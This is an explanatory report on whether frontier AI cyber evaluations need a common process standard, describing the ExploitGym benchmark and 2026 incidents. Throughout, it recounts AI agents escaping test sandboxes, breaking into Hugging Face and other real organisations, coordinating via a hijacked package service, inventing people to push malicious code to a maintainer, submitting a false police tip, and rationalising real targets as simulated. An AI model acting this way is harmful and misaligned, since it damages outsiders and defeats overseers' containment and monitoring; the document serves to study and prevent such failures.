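# Does the frontier AI industry need a standard process for security evaluations of new models, and what would it have to specify?

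## What is a security evaluation of a new model, and how can the test itself do harm?

A security evaluation, or cyber evaluation, tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and usually want the results before release. In a typical test, the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task on its own with tools such as a command line. The target may be a single flawed program or a cyber range, a simulated network built for hacking exercises. The test normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. In 2026, several evaluations nonetheless reached real companies and people, and researchers, evaluators and governments began to ask whether the industry needs common rules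 for them.

### Why test before release, and who does it

A model that can turn a software flaw into a working break-in helps the software's owner learn which flaws to fix first, but it helps a thief just as much. Developers therefore want to know how strong this ability is before they decide who may use the model. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its model Astra after safety tests found "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. One way for a model to reach it is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended real systems without human help.

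AI companies do much of the testing themselves. They also use contractors such as the security firm Irregular, and they give early access to state bodies, notably the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account of its first year, argues that independent testers can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest, and that state testers can also draw on national-security knowledge. Universities build many of the tests. A single evaluation may therefore involve one organisation that wrote the tasks, another that hosts the machines and a developer that supplies the model, and it is not always clear which of them should have checked the network connection.

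### One evaluation from start to finish

ExploitGym is a good example because its builders published the method in detail, and because OpenAI was running it in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Testers begin by choosing what to measure. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Most earlier tests only required showing that a flaw existed, and models had become too good at them. Epoch AI, a research group, pointed out that scores were close to the maximum on the benchmarks first used to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so a large gap between the two models hardly showed. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough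 for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it.

The next step is to build the tasks. ExploitGym contains 898, all based on real vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers had already patched. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser), and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. Each task puts a rebuilt copy of the old, vulnerable version in a container, a sealed software environment that starts out identical every time. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and a running copy of the program to attack. To succeed, the agent must obtain a "flag", a secret string that it can reach only by running code it isn't authorized to run. AISI also uses this capture-the-flag format extensively, partly because a computer can score the results.

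Next, the testers connect the model to its tools. Wang and colleagues paired each model with the coding-agent software its developer recommends, or a close substitute, and gave it four processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory. They limited network access to an allowlist of permitted destinations, which let the agent fetch standard software packages and little else.

They also had the filters switched off. Released models come with these filters, called cyber classifiers, which block help with hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model: Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which is for organisations that apply and qualify. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with the filters off. With OpenAI's default filters on, it got no further than its opening request in 88.2%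 of cases, and in the rest it looked around but made no progress towards an exploit. A test with filters on would have given a score of zero, which helps in judging the filters but doesn't show what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

Switching off filters is one part of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best so that a test does not understate its abilities. AISI also uses better prompts, extra training and more capable supporting software, but it wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the level of capability that a determined attacker might reach. Even with filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds because it had been trained to.

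The runs are long and mostly unattended. Each agent got one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview averaged 102 minutes and 289 model calls per task. That comes to roughly 1,500 hours of agent time and 260,000 calls for one model on one benchmark. When the team raised the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks without levelling off, so the two-hour score was too low.

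A captured flag counted only if a second AI agent read the record of the run and judged that the first had used the assigned flaw rather than a shortcut. Wang and colleagues checked two of these judges against 58 runs that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. One judge agreed with the labels on all 58 runs, and the other on 56. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but got credit for 157, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but got credit for 120.

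The last step is to read the transcripts, the logs of everything the agent did. The researchers learned from them what caused those gaps. Usually the agent had found an easier flaw next to the assigned one and switched to it. In rarer cases it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for entirely new ways in. Wang and colleagues rightly treat this behavior as an important sign of capability. It is also an early warning to anyone responsible for the sandbox that a capable agent may reach its goal by a route that nobody assigned.

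Scores on ExploitGym have since climbed fast. In May 2026, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17.5% of the total. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4%, compared with 30.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1, all without production safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In November, a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, reached 48.5% (Radar Digital, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*, 2026).

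Testers have responded by using targets that more closely resemble real systems. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "elite" ones. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, also has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was defending the network. The error did no harm, but it shows that an experienced state evaluator can misconfigure its flagship test.

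### Why an informative test is also a hazardous one

Nearly every choice that makes the result trustworthy also removes some protection for outsiders. The filters are the clearest example. OpenAI runs ExploitGym without them to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities", according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The company is judging its own safeguards, but its conclusion fits what Wang and colleagues saw when they turned the filters back on.

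The model under test is often the strongest its developer has, and it is tested because nobody yet knows what it can do. The people who design the sandbox therefore have only the previous model to go by, which can be a poor guide. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. An engineer who had designed the sandbox around Sol's results would have badly underestimated the next model.

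A test range realistic enough to be informative can also lead a model to mistake a real company's systems for part of the test. In four incidents examined in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An agent given those instructions has some reason to assume that any server it reaches is part of the exercise. In the UK AISI's tests, the internet connection was deliberate, and Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Whether such tests need a live connection is disputed.

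Hard goals can also lead an agent to exceed the limits of a test. Wang and colleagues concede that some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, since they don't have a known solution for every one. An agent told to complete an impossible task can stop and report failure, or it can look for a way around the task. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to test which one a model does. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If that improvement holds outside the evaluation, it removes much of the hazard. But testers can only establish this by testing, and they must test again for each new model.

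These problems are worse because people see little of what happens during a test. A single benchmark can involve hundreds of thousands of model calls, too many for a few researchers to follow live, so they read much of the output afterwards, if at all. In 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million past transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it had flagged. One of the four incidents dated from January, and the company did not find it until at least six months later.

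A developer could avoid most of these dangers by testing more gently: leaving filters on, giving the model weak tools and choosing easy targets. But it would learn much less, and might release a model because of a low score that an attacker could easily beat. Cheng and colleagues observe that misjudging a model does more harm the more capable the model is. The developer therefore has to make the test safer through the arrangements around it.

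### What "standardised evaluation" can mean

Some people who call for standardised evaluations want common measurements, so that a score from one laboratory means the same as a score from another. Published results for GPT-5.5 support their case. Wang and colleagues' count works out at 13.4% of ExploitGym. A month later, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gave 25.95% for a model of the same name on a benchmark of the same name. A longer time limit may explain some of the difference, but nobody could tell that from the numbers. Work on shared measurement was under way by the summer. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described a classified benchmarking process that US federal agencies had to set up by 1 August, and a benchmark that Anthropic was creating with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to grade jailbreaks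 (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) by their consequences.

Others want common thresholds, meaning agreed results above which a developer must hold a model back or add protections. At present, OpenAI sets its own Critical threshold, and crossing it led the company to delay Astra and strengthen safeguards before releasing it. AISI began work on capability thresholds in its first year, but it thought the science was too young for an evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

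The accidents of 2026 raised the question of common rules for conducting the test. An agreed document setting out such rules, called a process standard, would cover what the agent can reach, who watches it, who approves the start, who may restart after an accident and whom the testers must tell. These rules are separate from the scores. Two laboratories could run identical tasks, get identical results and apply the same pass mark, while one worked on a disconnected machine with an engineer on duty and the other left its agent on an open connection over a weekend.

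Rules of conduct also differ in how strongly they bind. Guidance is published advice that anyone may ignore. AISI's *Early lessons* is weaker still, since the institute says it wants to start a conversation and is not offering robust recommendations. A consensus standard is drafted and approved jointly by companies, customers, officials and other interested parties, under the procedure of a standards organisation such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Following it is voluntary in principle, but a customer may write it into a contract, and a court may consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A legal duty comes from a statute or regulation, and an authority can punish those who breach it.

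A text can move from one of these forms to another. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes the US National Electrical Code, which becomes law in a state or city only when the government there adopts it. A government institute can publish guidance within weeks, whereas an ISO standard commonly takes about three years. By comparison, the best ExploitGym score rose from 17.5% to 48.5% in the six months after May 2026, though looser time limits may explain part of the rise.

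## What went wrong in the evaluations of 2026?

The accidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and in a test environment that Irregular provides to several developers, with further cases at Meta and Google. No tester told a model to attack an outsider, but people decided what the agents could connect to, what instructions they got and whether to continue after an alert. In most of these cases, a different decision would have kept outsiders safe.

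### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to go public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in to part of the company's production systems that AI agents carried out from start to finish over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected them. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were or which model ran them.

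Its staff then had trouble investigating the attack, which had come from a test run with safety filters off. When they sent the attack log to leading commercial models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. They had to analyze the more than 17,000 recorded events on their own machines, using an open-weight model, which anybody can download.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a stronger internal research model, and they were looking for the solutions to ExploitGym, which they had inferred Hugging Face might hold. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said the agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read the remaining two. OpenAI distinguishes these from the Hugging Face breach, where the agents compromised the platform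 itself.

OpenAI's August technical report traces the trouble to the spring. OpenAI had meant the test to run without direct internet access. Agents could install software through a package service inside the research network and do little else, but many jobs shared that service and a single login to it. Agents in training runs began to misuse the service, including by leaving notes for one another. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the misuse, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service.

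A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and to get further into the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to both the technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A week later the agents' traffic knocked the service out. This time the responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and deployed a rebuilt version that fixed the known flaws. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same service. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the processing units that handle datasets for Hugging Face and copied four of its private code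 repositories.

OpenAI did not at first notice its connection to the Hugging Face breach. When it contacted Hugging Face about the published breach on 17 July, it did so only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It began investigating after an alert on 19 July, triggered by a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems. A day later, it connected the two incidents when credentials it had recovered matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Without the attack on its own systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

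No checklist could have named the software flaws in advance, because they were new, but one could have covered OpenAI's decisions about how to respond. OpenAI employees saw part of the problem around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time the work continued or soon restarted. By 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board that responders had identified on 27 June. OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

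Part of the reason is where the tests ran. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an OpenAI staff member who said that the company carefully monitors agents on its coding platform, Codex, but runs models under evaluation on a separate system that it does not monitor by default. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the technical report supports the claim. In it, OpenAI writes that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research. The company estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have helped only if the person who got the page had stopped the run, and the run continued after an alert arrived on 27 June.

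The test also gave agents an incentive to go outside it. In OpenAI's runs, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work. Dropping the 198 tasks would remove much of this incentive, but some may be too hard only for today's models, and a benchmark needs hard tasks to stay useful.

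Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six unpaid days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. But Redwood Research says the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The public has only OpenAI's account of the 27 June decision, which matters more than any other to someone designing a process.

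### Irregular's environment and its customers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations from a test environment that Irregular had built. It told Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Both companies had thought the test machines were offline, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

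The evaluations caused limited but real damage. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An internal research model broke into another company's application. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

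Anthropic acknowledges that someone would have caught the error by checking every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs live, or reading the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to step in.

The prompts made things worse. They falsely told Claude that it was offline and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. So a single wrong assumption about the network caused errors in both the machines' settings and the model's instructions.

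These three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. That proportion is a poor estimate of how often a connected agent attacks somebody. Calculating that rate would require the number of runs that actually had a connection, which Anthropic's July figures do not include.

Anthropic later corrected its July account in two respects. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, it found runs that its first search had missed, including the fourth incident, from January. In September it withdrew its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), largely because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers then re-ran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos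 5 kept attacking even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had earned some praise in July for stopping once it concluded that its target was real, continued in most of the reruns.

Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, which makes the model part of the cause. But that hardly excuses the evaluation process, because Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in environments without internet access.

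OpenAI's models had the same problem in a misconfigured Irregular test. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, they reached the public internet on 29 July and exploited a real web domain that they mistook for part of the exercise. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own three incidents two days earlier. If CyberScoop has the date right, that warning was not enough to protect OpenAI's test. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other laboratories. An evaluator with many customers can repeat one mistake for all of them, and a developer cannot prevent that by tightening only its own rules.

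Meta and Google had cases too. *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that in Meta's case, as in Anthropic's, the test environment inadvertently gave models access to real systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) names Google among the companies whose models got out of test environments and hacked real organisations, and links to a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had hacked three companies.

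Nobody knows how many more there were. Johnson writes that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Anthropic's later, wider search of its transcripts found only the four incidents at that level of severity. If there were thousands, most would have to be milder cases or cases at companies that have not looked as hard. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security firm SentinelOne told Bloomberg that some victims may never find out.

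### AISI's open connection

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of an existing cyber range with a new one, in which seven models made a total of 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team was reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

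By then the activity had been going on since 25 July. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, prevented harm in them.

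Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Counting actions exaggerates the difference between the models because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so it is fairer to compare runs. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models stayed in bounds in all of the remaining 44 runs.

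These percentages are imprecise. Even if every run were independent, samples of this size would be compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5, and from under 1% to about 15% for Sol (95% Wilson intervals). But the runs were not independent, because one bad run could lead to another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

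Faulty prompts also make the comparison less reliable. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. Unless that error affected both models equally, it may account for part of the gap between 21% and 3%. It can't explain every case, since some agents went out of bounds even though they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The figures show only that, under these conditions, the behaviour was common enough in Mythos 5 to appear repeatedly in a few dozen runs, and that it was not confined to one developer's models.

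AISI's process failure was relying on an outdated decision. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and could have used them here. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone either, because until then it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction. Afterwards AISI checked about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic reported in October that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

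In the same month, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which analysed why the model had acted as it did. The researchers re-created the evaluation as a simulation, observed the model's behaviour and asked it about the scope of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is hard to explain if the model had innocently mistaken the real world for a test. Other models, from more than one developer, gave similar results, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

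This method has an obvious weakness, because a model in a simulation is correct when it says so. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. AISI (2026) draws a simpler rule from the episode, which is that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

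### Anthropic's October review and the police tip

Tests that have nothing to do with hacking can go wrong in the same way. On 9 October Anthropic published a review of unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, had the job of making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then performing them. On 18 July it landed on a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, which included a police tip form. It filled in the form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

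The tip did little damage. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught it before it reached detectives. The delay angered the police, who called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". The public learned of the tip 12 weeks after it was submitted.

Anthropic had forbidden the agent to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, type in personal data or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out sending forms. A list of forbidden actions will nearly always have such a gap. A connection that let the agent read pages but send nothing would have stopped the tip regardless of the instructions, but it would also have ruled out many of the tasks that the test was meant to generate.

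The review also covered worse behaviour, in which Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that its owners charged for. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Which causes recur

Claims Journal and Johnson give too little detail on Meta and Google for a close comparison. The other cases compare as follows.

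| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's models at Irregular | OpenAI's models at Irregular | AISI | Anthropic's web-page test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who ran the test** | OpenAI | Anthropic, in an environment built by Irregular | Irregular | AISI | Anthropic |
| **Internet access intended?** | No, only package installation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Who noticed** | Hugging Face saw the break-in; an alert at OpenAI led to its source | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | Irregular reported it | AISI's security team | Anthropic |
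| **How long it took** | 11 days from internet access to the alert that opened the investigation | About three months for the oldest of the first three; at least six for the fourth | At most six days until it was public | Three days to the alert, then one hour to contain | About two months |
| **Who was harmed** | Hugging Face; holders of accounts on other services | Three organisations, and others in the fourth incident | The owner of a real domain | No lasting harm found; agents targeted open-source maintainers | Philadelphia police received a false tip |
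| **When it became public** | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 30 July; the fourth on 9 September | 4 August | 4 August | 9 October |
| **What failed in the process** | Staff let the run continue after an alert; isolation rested on one shared service | Nobody checked the connection; prompts were false and set no limits | Misconfigured connection | Outdated decision on access; faulty prompts; no purpose-built monitoring | Instructions with a gap; slow detection |

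Weak monitoring was the most common failure. In every case with a detailed public account, nobody was following the agents closely as they worked. The first sign came from the victim, from a tool built to catch ordinary intruders, or from someone rereading old transcripts. AISI did best, but even its agents had three days before they were caught. Detection also depended partly on luck, and a process that relies on luck will miss incidents. Anthropic might not have looked when it did without OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI might not have found the source when it did without a second, unrelated attack.

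Gaps in the instructions come up almost as often. Anthropic's prompts at Irregular put nothing off limits, AISI's did not forbid approaching outsiders, and those for the web-page test did not cover forms. Better instructions take little effort to write, and there is some evidence that they work. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran models with the instructions and supporting software of its released coding product, instead of the bare setup it uses to test research models. It found that their tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its usual level. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, the instructions may explain only part of the drop. Testing a model's full strength may also require the bare setup, in which case evaluators would need other safeguards.

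Tasks that the agent could not complete as intended contributed to the problems at OpenAI, AISI and Irregular. At Irregular, Claude sometimes could not reach its fictional target and looked for another. None of the three organisations meant to set an impossible task. Checking that each task can be solved within its limits would be tedious for a large benchmark, but it is ordinary quality control and would also make the scores more reliable. AISI has begun adding such checks.

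The models had internet access for different reasons. At Irregular, and apparently at Meta, people were wrong about whether a connection existed, and they could have found out beforehand by trying to reach an outside address. The same check would have found no problem at OpenAI, because the agents got out through a service that they were supposed to use. At AISI it would only have confirmed that access was open, which everybody knew. A rule requiring only that evaluators verify that the test is offline would have prevented the Irregular incidents, but not what happened at OpenAI or AISI. OpenAI needed isolation that would hold if one component failed, and AISI needed someone to ask, before each new generation of models, whether open access was still worth the risk.

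The models' own behaviour was also a recurring problem, though it is improving, at least at Anthropic. In a simulated replication of a capture-the-flag exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still far too high to rely on good behaviour instead of containment. Anthropic's pre-release testing had not revealed the problem either.

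Other features appeared in only one or two of the cases. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier that was supposed to hold, Anthropic's used access that had been left open, and AISI's never left their sandbox. Agents worked together at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at AISI, but they worked alone in each of Anthropic's four incidents. The agents did not always need great skill. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude got into other people's systems with basic techniques, and a small model on an ordinary web task entered misleading information in a police form. Rules that covered only the strongest models, or only hacking tests, would have missed some of these incidents. The OpenAI case is the only one with a record of staff seeing the warning while the test was running, two weeks before the break-in, and letting the test continue.

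## Who is asking for a common process, and on what grounds?

Calls for stronger rules began within days of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. By December they had come from testing companies, state evaluators, academics, security consultants and members of parliament. These groups disagree about what the rules should cover and whether they should be mandatory. Several have a stake in the outcome, because they ran the tests that failed or sell the remedy they recommend.

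### Organisations whose own tests failed

Irregular is in the most awkward position because it makes its living from security evaluations and knows better than almost anyone how they go wrong. Its misconfigured environments had let several developers' models onto the internet. In August the company said it was working with others in the cybersecurity industry on new standards, Claims Journal reported. It named no partners and described no draft. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, thinks certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, because a test should come as close as possible to the threat it is meant to measure.

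In November Lahav said that the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that Irregular had fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The repair may well have been quick, but the oldest of the first three break-ins by Anthropic's models had gone unnoticed for about three months.

AISI has acted more publicly. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own incident, and on 1 October it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which describes the changes that let it resume most of its work, in the hope of helping other evaluators. Its broader appeal, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), followed on 12 October. That paper warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that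 risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. That would make it hard for the institute to demand rules the companies dislike, even if its staff supported them.

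On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Training is relevant here because OpenAI's agents first misused the package service during training runs, weeks before the ExploitGym breakout. OpenAI's long-term aim is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. It admits that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify these practices, and if other developers adopt it, the company will have written the first draft of rules that apply to itself.

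### Critics and security specialists

Booth published some of the earliest reactions on 24 July. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and scheming, called the breakout a wake-up call about loss of control and the security of the laboratories. He asked what to expect from much more powerful models if a developer could not contain this one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supported stronger containment but wanted people to prepare for a world in which "even best practices aren't really good enough". Neither laid out a common process, and Wildeford's remark implies that a laboratory could follow every rule in one and still have an accident.

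Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit high-risk systems, including those inside nuclear power plants, and once worked for OpenAI as a safety contractor. Nuclear plants often have an air gap, which means operators physically cut critical systems off from the internet. Khlaaf pointed out that OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading packages. The later technical report showed that the agents escaped through that service. Her comparison works well for the standard of isolation but less well for the size of the harm, because the victims of the 2026 accidents lost data, credentials and staff time, and a nuclear accident can do far more damage.

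Security companies wanted the same physical isolation. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture, who said on 30 July that testers now "need true air gap". Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl agreed that developers should consider an air gap, and suggested an industry-wide discussion of whether to slow down. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology said that the industry needs a safe place to test these models and that his company has one. His statement is close to an advertisement, but he may still be right about the need.

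Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, made the clearest demand for common rules. She said in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) that labs, researchers and governments urgently need a new science and minimum standards so that models no longer have a motive to cheat on tests. She also called for rules to be "enforced uniformly and fairly". METR evaluates models and would probably gain influence if testing rules became stricter.

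The calls broadened in the autumn. On 21 September, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) faulted both current testing and the way the United States governs emerging risks. Three weeks later, an international group of scientists, including dozens of Canadian academics, called for better containment and warned that more damaging incidents would follow without it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

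### Proposals from researchers

Some of this work began before the accidents. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, ran workshops from October to December 2025 with AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier laboratories. RUSI (2026) drew on 39 experts to produce a matrix that matches each kind of access an outside evaluator might get with its risks. The taskforce started with the dangers of giving evaluators access, but most of the trouble in 2026 came from what the model did during the test.

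In July, Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, proposed a protocol that outsiders could inspect. Before a run, testers would:

- state its objective and scope
- list the agent's tools and credentials and every route out of the environment
- test those routes
- decide who is responsible for pausing the run, raising the alarm and notifying others

They would also keep the network records and transcripts. Siddik had only OpenAI's and Anthropic's preliminary accounts, and warns that these don't establish a common technical cause or a rate of recurrence. The later cases fit the protocol fairly well, but nothing in this list would have made AISI ask whether a known, intended connection was still wise.

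The most developed proposal comes from Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) begins by contrasting tests of ordinary software with tests of agents. An ordinary program that fails a test stops until a developer changes it, but an agent can make a new plan, write itself a tool, hand work to another agent or look for information elsewhere, all within one run. Because the test gives the agent a goal and leaves the method open, the real internet becomes useful to it if the intended route doesn't work.

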